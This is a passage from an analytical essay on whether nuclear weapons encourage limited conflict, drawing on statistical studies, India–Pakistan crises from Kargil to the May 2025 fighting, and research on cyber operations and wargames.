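Ideally, we would compare India and Pakistan with an India and Pakistan that never both acquired nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith tried to approximate this with a method called synthetic control. They took other pairs of states with a history of conflict, in which at most one state had nuclear weapons, and mixed them in whatever proportions best reproduced the rivalry's record before both sides had the bomb. They then used the mixture to estimate how much the rivals would have fought afterwards if one side had stayed non-nuclear. Synthetic India–Pakistan, for example, is 57% Egypt–Israel and 32% Greece–Turkey, with small contributions from two Latin American pairs.

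Only three rivalries had enough data for this:

- **India and Pakistan:** conflict rose well above the synthetic estimate after 1990, when the study treats Pakistan as having become a nuclear power.
- **China and India:** after India's acquisition in 1988, conflict stayed close to the synthetic estimate, and both soon fell to around zero.
- **The United States and North Korea:** conflict after 2006 was lower than the synthetic estimate, though there were only four years of data.

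An increase in one case out of three is poor support for a general rule. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested a narrower version, based on their reading of Powell's model, which predicts more conflict when the weaker state cares more about the dispute. They judged that this described both Pakistan and North Korea, but conflict increased in only one of the two cases. For China and India, where neither side cared much about the border, they predicted less conflict than the synthetic estimate. Conflict stayed close to the estimate instead, though it could hardly have gone lower once both were near zero.

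The two negative results have weaknesses. The synthetic versions of these rivalries matched the earlier record less closely than the India–Pakistan version did. The data stop in 2010, before the China–India confrontations of 2017 and 2020. Scoring conflict by pairs of countries can also miss attacks on their allies. In 2010, a North Korean submarine almost certainly sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 of its crew, but those deaths do not count towards the score for North Korea and the United States.

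The one positive result is also open to doubt. Bailo and Goldsmith date the start of the Kashmir insurgency to 1987, three years before their date for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, so some of the later violence may have grown out of a conflict already under way. They also suspect that scholars study India and Pakistan so much because the pair seems to fit the theory. If so, the pair can't serve as an independent test of it.

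The effect of nuclear weapons on conflict may also change over time. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that acquiring nuclear weapons made states more likely to respond in kind to military challenges, and made other states more likely to respond in kind to theirs, but that both effects later reversed. The first decade of a nuclear rivalry may therefore be a poor guide to later decades.

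### Counting Kargil

The 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan killed more than 1,000 people, which meets the usual threshold for a war, but Powell uses it as an example of low-level conflict. Kargil is evidence against the claim that nuclear weapons prevent wars if it counts as a war, and evidence for the paradox if it counts as a small conflict.

A single reclassification can matter this much because wars between nuclear-armed states are rare. If a dataset had 1,115 nuclear-armed pair-years and no wars, the estimated risk of war would be zero, and any group with one war would look infinitely more dangerous. Adding one war to the nuclear-armed pairs would raise their estimated risk to about 0.09% a year.

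Kroenig and Trager avoid the problem only because their data end in 1992. In Bailo and Goldsmith's study, the scores around the 1999 Kargil war are higher than those around the India–Pakistan wars of 1965 and 1971, even though more soldiers died in the earlier wars. Their top category for deaths starts at 1,000, so all three wars get the same fatality score, and their five-year average also includes the tension before Kargil.

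### Conflict that the datasets miss

Researchers who count only open threats and uses of force miss much of what rivals do to each other. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. They added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. A podcast episode about their work, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, lists the main forms of indirect conflict as proxy warfare, military assistance, covert action and cyber operations.

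This result bears more directly on sabotage than the others do. But nuclear-armed states also tend to have large intelligence services and interests in distant wars, which would make indirect conflict more common even if the weapons had no effect. Indirect conflict is also a broad category, so the total could rise because states armed each other's enemies more often, even if they didn't sabotage each other any more than before.

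### What the numbers can show about the mechanism

Even if small conflicts were well established to have increased, we would not know whether the cause was bold attackers or timid victims. A study would have to measure the danger of escalation and identify who attacked and who gave way to separate these explanations. Kroenig and Trager measure the nuclear balance and find that disputes were more common when it was more stable, which favours Snyder's explanation. But they record only whether a pair of states had a dispute in a given year, so their result could hide differences between how strong and weak states behaved.

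Sanaei studied challengers and targets separately. The key variable was the risk that a state's nuclear weapons would go off in a conflict without its leaders' authorization. Nobody can observe this risk directly, so Sanaei estimated it, partly from state characteristics that should raise it. States with riskier arsenals faced fewer challenges and were less likely to respond to those they did face. This fits Schelling's idea that shared danger discourages both attack and resistance. However, the test covers challenges from all kinds of states, and the model behind it assumes that the challenger has no nuclear weapons.

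*Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000. It found that opponents of nuclear-armed states held back from violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. A government may hold back because it fears nuclear war, defeat in a conventional war, or the loss of foreign support, and a dispute dataset would record the same restraint in each case.

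## What do India and Pakistan show?

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since British India divided into the two countries in 1947. Each governs part of the territory, and a military boundary called the Line of Control separates the two parts. According to Kapur, India would accept this line as a permanent border, while Pakistan's leaders want more of Kashmir. Both countries could probably have assembled nuclear weapons at short notice by the late 1980s, and both tested them in May 1998.

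India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of all conflict between nuclear-armed states in Bailo and Goldsmith's data, so much of the evidence for the paradox depends on them. They have had six military crises since their nuclear tests. In the first three, India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control. In the last three, it struck back, each time deeper inside Pakistan.

### Kargil, 1999

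Early in 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near the town of Kargil and occupied a strip of mountains 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. From there they could threaten the road that supplied Indian forces further north. India did not expect the incursion. Its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had recently visited Pakistan to sign agreements on reducing nuclear danger, and India had lowered its alert level along the line.

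Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, describes how slowly Indian commanders discovered the size of the incursion. A patrol vanished on 5 May. The local brigade then found signs of about 100 intruders, raised its estimate to 800 by the middle of the month, and later raised it again. Infantry attacks up the steep slopes went badly, so India began air strikes on 26 May. Five days later, Pakistan's foreign secretary declared that "we will not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal" to defend the country's territory. Most observers took this as a veiled nuclear threat.

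In 1965, India had answered a Pakistani attack on Kashmir by widening the war to other parts of the border. This time it kept even its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control. It increased its force in the area from fewer than 10 battalions to more than 50 and retook the peaks one at a time.

Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington on 4 July seeking a face-saving way out. President Clinton told him to withdraw unconditionally and offered little more than a promise to take a "personal interest" in Kashmir. The fighting had mostly stopped by mid-July, after more than 1,000 deaths. Pakistan had lost hundreds of soldiers and kept none of the ground, and in October its army overthrew Sharif.

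### The mobilisation of 2001–02

Gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001. India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and massed about 500,000 troops along the border in the largest mobilisation in its history. It demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty suspects, close the militants' training camps and stop fighters from crossing into Kashmir. George Fernandes, then India's defence minister, later told Kapur that India would have started a conventional war after another attack.

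Pervez Musharraf, the general who now ruled Pakistan, banned both groups in January 2002, and fewer fighters crossed for a while. Then, on 14 May, gunmen killed 32 people at an Indian army camp at Kaluchak, most of them soldiers' relatives. By Fernandes's account this should have led to war, but India did not attack. Kapur argues that India held back because it had lost the advantage of surprise, worried about the losses in a conventional war and the risk of a nuclear one, and did not want to anger the United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Indian troops began to withdraw in October, although Pakistan had never handed over the suspects.

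Both governments said they had won. Krepon's 2005 essay for the Stimson Center, an American research organisation, quotes Musharraf's boast that "we have defeated an enemy without fighting a war", while Vajpayee said that the mobilisation had sent a message and the message was working. Krepon worried that if both sides thought brinkmanship had succeeded, they would be inclined to try it again. In the short term, though, relations improved. The two armies agreed a ceasefire along the Line of Control, air and rail links reopened, and peace talks began.

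### From Mumbai to Balakot

In November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people in Mumbai over three days. A few months later, Pakistan's government acknowledged that part of the attack had been planned in Pakistan. India suspended peace talks with Pakistan and pressed other governments to isolate it, but took no military action.

India changed course in 2016. After militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that its troops had crossed the Line of Control at night and attacked militants' staging posts. Pakistan denied that any such raid had happened, which also removed its reason to retaliate.

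In February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama. Twelve days later, Indian jets bombed a site near Balakot, beyond Kashmir in undisputed Pakistani territory. The next day, Pakistan sent aircraft to strike across the Line of Control, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. It released him two days later, and the crisis ended. According to South Asian Voices, an online journal on the region's security, India had reportedly deployed a nuclear submarine to deter Pakistan.

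### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in a tourist meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack. According to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), Pakistan denied this and called the killings a false-flag operation. India then suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system between the two countries, and Pakistan warned that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

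*Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the American political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the fighting that followed. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites, seven of them in or near Kashmir. The other two were in Muridke and Bahawalpur, towns in Pakistan's heartland of Punjab that have had links to Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed for decades. India had not attacked so deep in Punjab since the 1971 war. It avoided Pakistani military targets and described the strikes as "focused, measured, and non-escalatory".

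Within hours, Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. It later claimed six, and Clary found evidence for up to four. Over the next three days, both sides shelled each other across the Line of Control and attacked with armed drones, which neither had used against the other in this way before. For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India.

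By 10 May, India was hitting Pakistani military bases. One was Nur Khan, an airbase close to the capital. BusinessWorld reported that it is just over a mile from the organisation that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Pakistan's foreign minister said this attack left his country with "no option but to retaliate".

A ceasefire took effect later that day. Clary credits the United States with a major role, especially in the final hours. Indian officials give a different account. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff at the time, says in Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) that Pakistan asked for the ceasefire while India had more waves of strikes planned. He thinks Pakistan asked because it believed its own strikes had achieved their purpose. If so, the fighting stopped partly because each side could believe it had done enough.

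The death toll is still uncertain, but Clary estimates that fewer than 200 people died. Pakistan said the first night's strikes had killed 40 civilians. India said the strikes had killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts India's figure because Pakistan had expected an attack and had been clearing people out of likely targets. More than a year later, The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026) reported that India had inscribed the names of six military dead on its national war memorial. Kimball and Liang's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (2025) calls these four days the worst direct military violence between the two countries since Kargil.

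The ceasefire broke down within hours and then held, apart from minor exchanges of fire. In July 2026, Indian troops fought for about two hours in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control and said they had stopped militants from crossing. Kunitsyna (2026), writing for the Russian broadcaster Vesti and citing India's NDTV, described the fighting as the first major breach since May 2025.

India's responses became much stronger over this period, but the attacks that provoked them did not become deadlier:

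| Attack | People killed | India's military response |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, December 2001 | 9 | Mobilised about 500,000 troops but did not attack |
| Mumbai, November 2008 | 166 | None |
| Uri, September 2016 | 19 | Ground raid just across the Line of Control |
| Pulwama, February 2019 | 40 | Air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory |
| Pahalgam, April 2025 | 26 | Missile and drone strikes as far as Punjab, then on military bases |

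### Kapur's case against the paradox

Most scholars of South Asia cite the stability–instability paradox to explain this violence, but when Kapur reviewed their work in 2005, he found that they meant opposite things by it. Some said India and Pakistan could fight small wars because nuclear war was out of the question, while others said they could because both sides feared nuclear war.

Kapur uses "paradox" only for the first explanation, Snyder's, and tests it against the military balance. India had about twice as many active troops and combat aircraft as Pakistan and 1.7 times as many tanks. Because India spread its army across a large country, the two sides were roughly equal near the border, and Pakistan might have had an advantage for the first few weeks of a war. But after about three weeks, India could have had 25 divisions facing Pakistan's 21, and after six weeks it could have had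 28. Over several months, it could have cut Pakistan's lines of communication and captured important territory.

If both governments had been sure such a war would stay conventional, Pakistan would have had little protection against a crushing response and good reason to leave Kashmir alone. India would have had little reason to hold back. Instead, in the 1990s and at Kargil, Pakistan supported an insurgency in Indian Kashmir and then sent in its own soldiers, while India refrained even from attacking the insurgents' bases on the Pakistani side. Kapur concludes that nuclear danger shielded Pakistan's attacks. This matches Case B in the earlier numerical example, in which a weaker state probes because its stronger victim fears that a fight might escalate.

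In Kapur's account, a border incursion is unlikely to start a nuclear war directly, but a full-scale Indian response might. Nuclear danger also draws in foreign governments. Pakistan wanted this because it hoped outside mediators would give it a better settlement than it could win by fighting. India has long insisted that the two countries settle Kashmir between themselves.

Kapur supports this account with interviews. Benazir Bhutto, twice Pakistan's prime minister, told him that senior army officers were convinced India "could not resort to conventional war" because of Pakistan's nuclear deterrent. Jalil Jilani, a senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry, said India had held back because a conventional conflict can always get out of hand. Two Indian writers on the 2001–02 mobilisation found that Indian planners did not know when Pakistan might use nuclear weapons and did not trust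 its generals to be careful with them.

Bailo and Goldsmith are not persuaded by the evidence from Bhutto. They point out that believing nuclear weapons will deter an invasion is different from being emboldened by them, and that she was out of office both when the insurgency began, which they date to 1987, and during Kargil. They are responding to statements Kapur quoted in a later article, but she went further when Kapur interviewed her in 2004. She said that in 1989, when she was prime minister, the ability to ward off an Indian attack may have led to the conclusion that a small uprising could draw the world's attention to Kashmir. That connects the weapons to the decision, but she was speaking fifteen years later about a policy she had reason to blame on the army.

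### What the dispute counts show

In a 2007 book, *Dangerous Deterrent*, Kapur also counted the months in which India and Pakistan had any military confrontation. Waris (2017), in *Nuclear Deterrence Failure in South Asia*, reports the figures:

| Period | Months with a dispute | All months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1989, before nuclear capability | 30 | 216 | 14% |
| 1990 to May 1998, undeclared capability | 73 | 101 | 72% |
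| June 1998 to 2002, after the tests | 45 | 55 | 82% |

Disputes became about five times as frequent once both countries could build nuclear weapons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the increase coincides with the start of the Kashmir insurgency, and a long insurgency with regular firing across the Line of Control produces disputes month after month. The 73 months with disputes are closer to one long conflict than to 73 separate decisions to fight. The 1998 tests changed the nuclear situation without a new insurgency starting at the same time, and the share of months with disputes then rose only from 72% to 82%.

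The starting date also matters. Pakistan suffered a crushing defeat in 1971, when its eastern half became Bangladesh, and the years that followed were unusually quiet. Waris defends starting in 1972 by arguing that the defeat changed Pakistan's whole approach to security. But the two countries fought three wars without nuclear weapons between 1947 and 1971.

The dispute counts cannot show whether Kapur's explanation or Snyder's is right, since both predict more disputes after 1990. They also give an exchange of fire in the mountains the same weight as the Kargil war, so they cannot show whether nuclear weapons made large wars less likely, which is what Ganguly's argument is about.

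### Did nuclear weapons prevent a larger war?

Kargil is Ganguly's main evidence that Pakistan's nuclear weapons restrained India. India had the forces to widen the war, the public was angry, an election was approaching, and the nationalist government felt betrayed so soon after signing agreements with Pakistan. Yet India did not cross the Line of Control. Ganguly finds two other explanations inadequate. The government had defied world opinion by testing nuclear weapons the year before, so it would hardly have held back for the sake of world opinion now. American diplomacy cannot be the whole explanation because the fighting continued for weeks after that diplomacy began. In Ganguly's view, Pakistan's nuclear weapons also explain why India could only threaten and negotiate after the attack on its parliament.

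Ganguly argues by elimination, but V. P. Malik, who commanded the Indian army during Kargil, supported one of the explanations that Ganguly rejects. Malik said that India stayed on its side of the line mainly because its leaders wanted international support. Bailo and Goldsmith contrast this statement, which Kapur quotes in 2008, with Ganguly's reasoning, and they think the available evidence cannot settle the matter. Kapur's own use of Malik shows the difficulty, because in 2005 he cited an interview with Malik as evidence that fear of a nuclear response had played at least some part.

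Ganguly writes that India and Pakistan fought all their earlier wars, with the possible exception of 1971, for limited aims and with considerable restraint. Neither side had much firepower, and their commanders had mostly trained under the British and could anticipate each other's tactics. If their wars were usually limited before either had nuclear weapons, another limited war in 1999 needs less explaining. However, India widened the war in 1965 and did not do so in 1999.

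In a paper for the Nautilus Institute, Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, also credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale war since 1998. All six crises since the tests stayed limited, but that record is too short to show that the risk was small. If each crisis had carried a 10% chance of full-scale war, there would still have been a 53% chance that all six would stay limited. Even at 30% per crisis, the chance would have been about 12%.

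Kapur and Ganguly disagree less than it may seem, since both think that Pakistan's weapons restrained India. Ganguly emphasises the large wars that this restraint may have prevented, while Kapur emphasises the smaller attacks that it allowed. Krepon's essay for the Stimson Center likewise separates the paradox into two claims, that nuclear weapons increase tension between rivals and that the rivals will nevertheless avoid a major war. Krepon thought in 2005 that South Asia had already amply demonstrated the first claim, but that it was too early to judge the second.

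### Does fear make leaders more careful?

Michael Cohen offers a different account in *How Nuclear South Asia is Like Cold War Europe* (2013). He thinks that the paradox explains both regions after all, and that instability at lower levels does not lead to repeated challenges in the long run, because leaders learn from the experience of believing that nuclear war is about to happen. Khrushchev had this experience over Cuba in 1962 and became more cautious. Musharraf may have had it during the ten-month standoff of 2002, after which he adopted a more moderate policy towards India.

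Krepon had noticed a similar pattern. By his count, the Cuban missile crisis came fourteen years after the Soviet Union became a nuclear power. Within a year of the crisis, the superpowers had set up a hotline and negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Kargil came perhaps ten years after India and Pakistan secretly acquired nuclear capabilities. On this view, the early years of a nuclear rivalry are the most dangerous, and a frightening crisis may end that dangerous period.

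The thaw after 2002 fits Cohen's theory, but it could also have had other causes. Kapur mentions growing international pressure on Pakistan to curb terrorism, India's new willingness to discuss Kashmir, and the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology abroad. Musharraf's public statements in 2002 suggest he thought he had won. He may have been frightened in private, but in that case the evidence for Cohen's theory has to come from what he did later, which the other causes could also explain.

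The later crises are harder for Cohen to explain. Musharraf left office in August 2008, and the Mumbai attack came three months later. A lesson that depends on a leader's personal fear may not pass to the next leader. Leaders may also learn the wrong lesson from a crisis that ends well. In a piece for BASIC, Nicholas Wheeler and Syed Ali Zia Jaffery warn that because India and Pakistan both claim success in May 2025, the next crisis may start at a higher level of violence.

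### Do the strikes of 2019 and 2025 settle the argument?

Kapur's 2005 article makes a prediction we can now check. After Kargil, Indian leaders began to think that Pakistan was exaggerating the danger of nuclear war. Fernandes reasoned that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons first, because India would lose part of its population in the exchange while Pakistan might disappear. Malik reasoned more simply that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without starting a nuclear one, India could too. He summed up the new policy as "All-out conventional war, no. Limited conventional war, yes."

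According to Kapur, greater confidence in nuclear stability should have made South Asia more peaceful, because India would be more willing to retaliate and Pakistan, knowing this, would stop provoking it. He thought the thaw in relations after 2002 was consistent with this, although he acknowledged that it had other causes.

The first half of the prediction came true when India hit back in 2016, 2019 and 2025. In terms of the numerical example, its leaders had come to believe that the risk of catastrophe was below the 0.4% at which the defender starts to resist. The second half did not come true, because militants attacked again at Pulwama after the 2016 raid and at Pahalgam after the 2019 air strike.

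Pakistan's government may not have ordered these attacks. It denies any part in the Pahalgam attack. Clary notes that India published little evidence linking Pakistan to the group responsible, though most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. Krepon had warned that extremists might welcome a crisis that both governments wanted to avoid. Threatening a government with retaliation is a poor way to prevent attacks by people it cannot control.

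It is also possible that Pakistan's nuclear weapons still protect it, but against fewer kinds of attack. India has never tried to seize Pakistani territory in these crises, and Clary found no sign that either side's piloted aircraft entered the other's airspace in 2025. Pakistan's generals may be willing to tolerate a few nights of missile strikes.

Kapur's later work fits these events better. In *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia* (2008), he argued that nuclear weapons had destabilised the region in two ways. They encouraged Pakistani provocations, and the resulting crises led India to adopt a more aggressive military posture, which could bring further conflict. Events over the next seventeen years roughly followed this pattern.

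Snyder's version of the paradox also gets some support. Since 2016, India, the stronger state, has repeatedly used limited force against nuclear-armed Pakistan, apparently because it was confident the fighting would stay limited. Nuclear threats were less prominent in 2025 than in many earlier crises, and Clary thinks both sides tried to calibrate their actions. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, used the paradox to explain why the fighting in May 2025 never became nuclear. However, Snyder's paradox was about an attacker seeking gains, as NATO feared the Soviet Union would, whereas India was mostly trying to punish attacks and deter more.

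Neither side of the argument is entirely right. Kapur's nuclear shield better explains the years up to Mumbai, when the weaker state attacked and the stronger one held back. Since 2016, India has behaved more like a state that trusts in nuclear stability. The rivalry seems to have moved from one version of the paradox towards the other as India's estimate of the danger fell.

India's leaders may also have underestimated the danger. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the strike on Nur Khan as more dangerous than India intended, and that neither government should conclude that it can fight without the risk of nuclear war. Pakistan has never made its red lines precise. Krepon lists four conditions that Khalid Kidwai, the general who oversaw Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, reportedly gave for using nuclear weapons: India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroys a large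 part of its army or air force, strangles its economy or destabilises it politically. Krepon points out that nobody outside Pakistan can say what counts as "large". Each strike on an airbase therefore brings India closer to the second red line by an unknown amount.

Some of the change in India's behaviour may have little to do with nuclear stability. Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014, and his government has responded with force to every major attack that Clary discusses, whereas its predecessor did not do so even after Mumbai. In 2025, both sides also used weapons that neither had owned in 2019. Long-range missiles and drones let a government strike deep inside a rival's territory without sending pilots over enemy air defences. A more hawkish government with better missiles might have hit Pakistan harder even if its view of the nuclear risk had not changed.

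### Causes that don't involve nuclear weapons

The Kashmir insurgency grew out of Indian misrule. Kapur describes how India arrested elected politicians, rigged elections and eroded the autonomy it had promised Kashmir. Ganguly adds that Kashmir's political institutions decayed just as more Kashmiris were going to school, following the news and wanting a say in politics. Pakistan exploited this anger and made the insurgency far more dangerous, but did not create it. The uprising might well have begun, and Pakistan might well have armed it, even if neither country had been close to having nuclear weapons.

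Pakistan had used similar methods before. In the 1980s, it supported Sikh insurgents in the Indian state of Punjab. It also went to war over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, long before it had nuclear weapons. India was not always content with the existing boundaries either. In 1984, it occupied the Siachen Glacier, a disputed area north of Kargil, saying that Pakistan was about to do the same.

Pakistan's army has its own reasons to continue the conflict. It has ruled the country directly for long periods, and a permanent threat from India helps to justify its budget and political power. According to Kapur, the army's institutional biases have also led it to prefer tactical gains to strategic ones, overrate what nuclear weapons can achieve, and ignore the lessons of past failures. All three biases were evident at Kargil, where the soldiers chose their positions well but their leaders assumed, with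 little or no evidence, that other countries would take Pakistan's side. Kapur still thinks the strategic situation would have produced a good deal of limited conflict even with a more sensible army.

These causes explain Pakistan's provocations better than they explain India's restraint. A local uprising and an ambitious army are enough to account for attacks on India, even without nuclear weapons. They do not explain why India, which had widened the 1965 war, refused to widen the 1999 war, or why it called off its largest mobilisation without a fight. Other influences, including American pressure, played a part, but India's restraint is hard to explain without fear of nuclear escalation. The evidence that nuclear weapons held India back is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made Pakistan attack.

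Other nuclear rivals have fewer reasons to fight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, notes that the United States is far from both Russia and China, has no direct territorial dispute with either, and does not face chronic terrorism from them. Without a dispute like Kashmir, the same nuclear stability might lead to far fewer clashes, or to forms of rivalry that don't need a shared border.

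## What do cyberattacks and sabotage of nuclear programmes show?

States can attack each other's computers without sharing a border. Cyber operations are also closer than the fighting in Kashmir to the sabotage envisaged under MAIM, since an attacker can slow a rival's project without killing anyone and then deny involvement. The other close precedent is the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, in which Israel and the United States tried to hold back one dangerous technology, first covertly and later by bombing.

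### The paradox in cyberspace

Governments constantly spy on and disrupt each other's networks, but few destructive cyberattacks have happened, despite warnings since the 1990s of attacks that would cripple whole societies. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay see this as another case of the stability–instability paradox in their chapter *Coercion through Cyberspace: The Stability-Instability Paradox Revisited*. A government that blacked out a rival's cities would risk military retaliation and might lose the benefits of networks that both countries use. Stealing documents carries much less of either risk, so rivals do it far more often.

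Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) concludes that "cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact". On this account, an attacker that could bomb a target at little risk would have less need to hack it.

Gartzke and Lindsay make an exception for cyberattacks on the systems that governments use to command their nuclear weapons. States lose little by showing rivals what their missiles can do, and nuclear deterrence works best when they do. But they have to keep cyberattacks secret, because a victim that learns of a weakness can repair it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this combination is dangerous. If one state has secretly disabled its rival's missiles, it stands firm in a crisis because it expects to win. The rival also stands firm, because it still believes its missiles work. The attacker can't correct this belief without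 losing its advantage, so neither side has a reason to back down.

### What the incident records contain

The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* presents a dataset of 433 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61% of them, simple disruption 28%, and more serious damage to systems 10.7%. The researchers scored severity from one (probing a network) to ten (mass deaths). They gave 115 operations a four, a few a five or six, and none a higher score.

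The operations forced concessions in only about 12 of 433 cases (2.8%). An earlier version of the dataset had about the same number among 266 incidents (4.5%), so the 167 incidents added since then included almost no concessions.

These totals show many small operations and no catastrophic ones, as Gartzke and Lindsay would expect. But small operations are also cheaper and easier, so they would probably be more common even if nobody feared retaliation. The totals therefore don't test the paradox. A test would have to compare rivals whose military balance is stable with rivals whose balance isn't, as Kroenig and Trager did for nuclear weapons.

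The records are more useful on whether cyber operations lead to war. Robert Jervis, who summarised the paradox in 1984, studied this question with Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), they found no case in which a state had answered another state's cyberattack with physical force. Even the most provocative attacks had brought mild responses, at least in public.

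They think cyberattacks reduce tensions in calm periods. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed 150 people. He allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond with violence. But the relief ended in January 2020, when the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

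Healey and Jervis also doubt that the calm will last. They judge escalation by the trend over decades, because few incidents can be proven to be responses to earlier ones. The Pentagon's central cyber force had nobody in 1988, 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, while operations that had once seemed risky became routine. Some of this growth must reflect the spread of computers, but Healey and Jervis argue that attackers also became bolder with old techniques. Campaign emails had been stolen before, for example, but in 2016 Russia took the new step of publishing them.

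They worry most about an acute crisis, in which the cyber tools that let governments avoid a fight in 2019 could help to start one. A cyberattack works best as a surprise, and the weakness it exploits may not stay open for long, so a government that expects war has a reason to attack early. Vulnerable bombers gave the superpowers a similar reason to strike first in the 1950s.

Secrecy limits all of this evidence. A victim may retaliate covertly, and outsiders may never connect its response to the original attack. Researchers also measure escalation in different ways, and *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) reports that existing studies often rely on stand-ins such as the number or severity of incidents. The absence of open military retaliation is well established up to 2020, but covert retaliation may have gone undetected.

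### Experiments with cadets and mock cabinets

Experiments avoid the problem of secrecy because researchers know exactly what each participant faced. Surveys by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, which Healey and Jervis discuss, found Americans much less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage. Unlike many scholars, Healey and Jervis don't find this reassuring, because a rival that expects a weak response has more reason to attack.

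In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked West Point cadets how the United States should respond to attacks, some of which were deniable because the attacker used cyber tools or a proxy group. Cadets were more likely to favour escalation after a deniable attack than after an open one, but they preferred milder responses.

The two findings are compatible because escalation here means responding at a higher rung than the original attack. Suppose a deniable attack is on rung 2 of a ten-rung ladder and an open attack is on rung 6. Responding to the deniable attack on rung 3 is escalation, but responding to the open attack on rung 5 is not, even though rung 5 is more violent. Sukin and Hedgecock explain the pattern with the logic of the paradox. Climbing one rung has much milder consequences near the bottom of the ladder than near the top, so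 governments should be more willing to do it near the bottom.

This casts some doubt on the idea that low-level sabotage has no consequences for the attacker. If victims usually hit back a little harder, an attacker has to expect a response, and several such exchanges could escalate the conflict considerably, but the experiment did not follow any exchange beyond the first response.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested a case closer to Gartzke and Lindsay's exception. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally matched rival. More than half the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Some teams learned that they could probably disable the rival's nuclear command system, and others that the rival could probably disable theirs.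 Some learned both, and some learned neither. Each team faced a limited crisis and then, in most games, a full invasion.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the limited crisis | Used nuclear weapons after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| It can disable the rival's system, and its own is safe | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can disable the other's | 38% | 11% |
| Only the rival can disable the other side's system | 28% | 0% |
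| Neither side can | 28% | 0% |

In the war games, no team used nuclear weapons in the limited crisis, and only 9% did after the invasion. All the teams that used them had a cyber weapon of their own, whereas most fears about cyberattacks on nuclear systems concern the victim, who might launch its missiles before losing the ability to. Players whose nuclear systems were vulnerable, and who had no cyber weapon, mostly said the vulnerability made them more cautious. Some tried to protect themselves by letting junior commanders or machines launch nuclear weapons, which would make an accidental war more likely.

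Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21% and 11% means little. The teams also had no live opponent, and their choices in the limited crisis did not affect what happened next, so the game could not show how two governments would react to each other over several moves. It does suggest that confidence in being able to disable a rival can be more dangerous than fear of being disabled.

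### Is constant contact stable?

Some strategists think a continual exchange of small attacks is normal in cyberspace and can be stable. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a strategy called persistent engagement. American operators would continually disrupt rivals' operations, including on foreign networks, instead of waiting for an attack and threatening to punish it.

Much of the theory comes from Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett's *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018). They argue that because connected states are always in contact, a state that holds back leaves the initiative to its rivals and gains no peace in return. Through frequent contact, rivals learn what each other will tolerate, a process that Schelling called tacit bargaining. In time they settle into an "agreed competition", in which both pursue advantages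 but stay below the level of armed conflict. In an essay for the law and national security publication Lawfare, Fischerkeller and Harknett recommend persistent engagement only for this competition and still favour deterrence for armed conflict.

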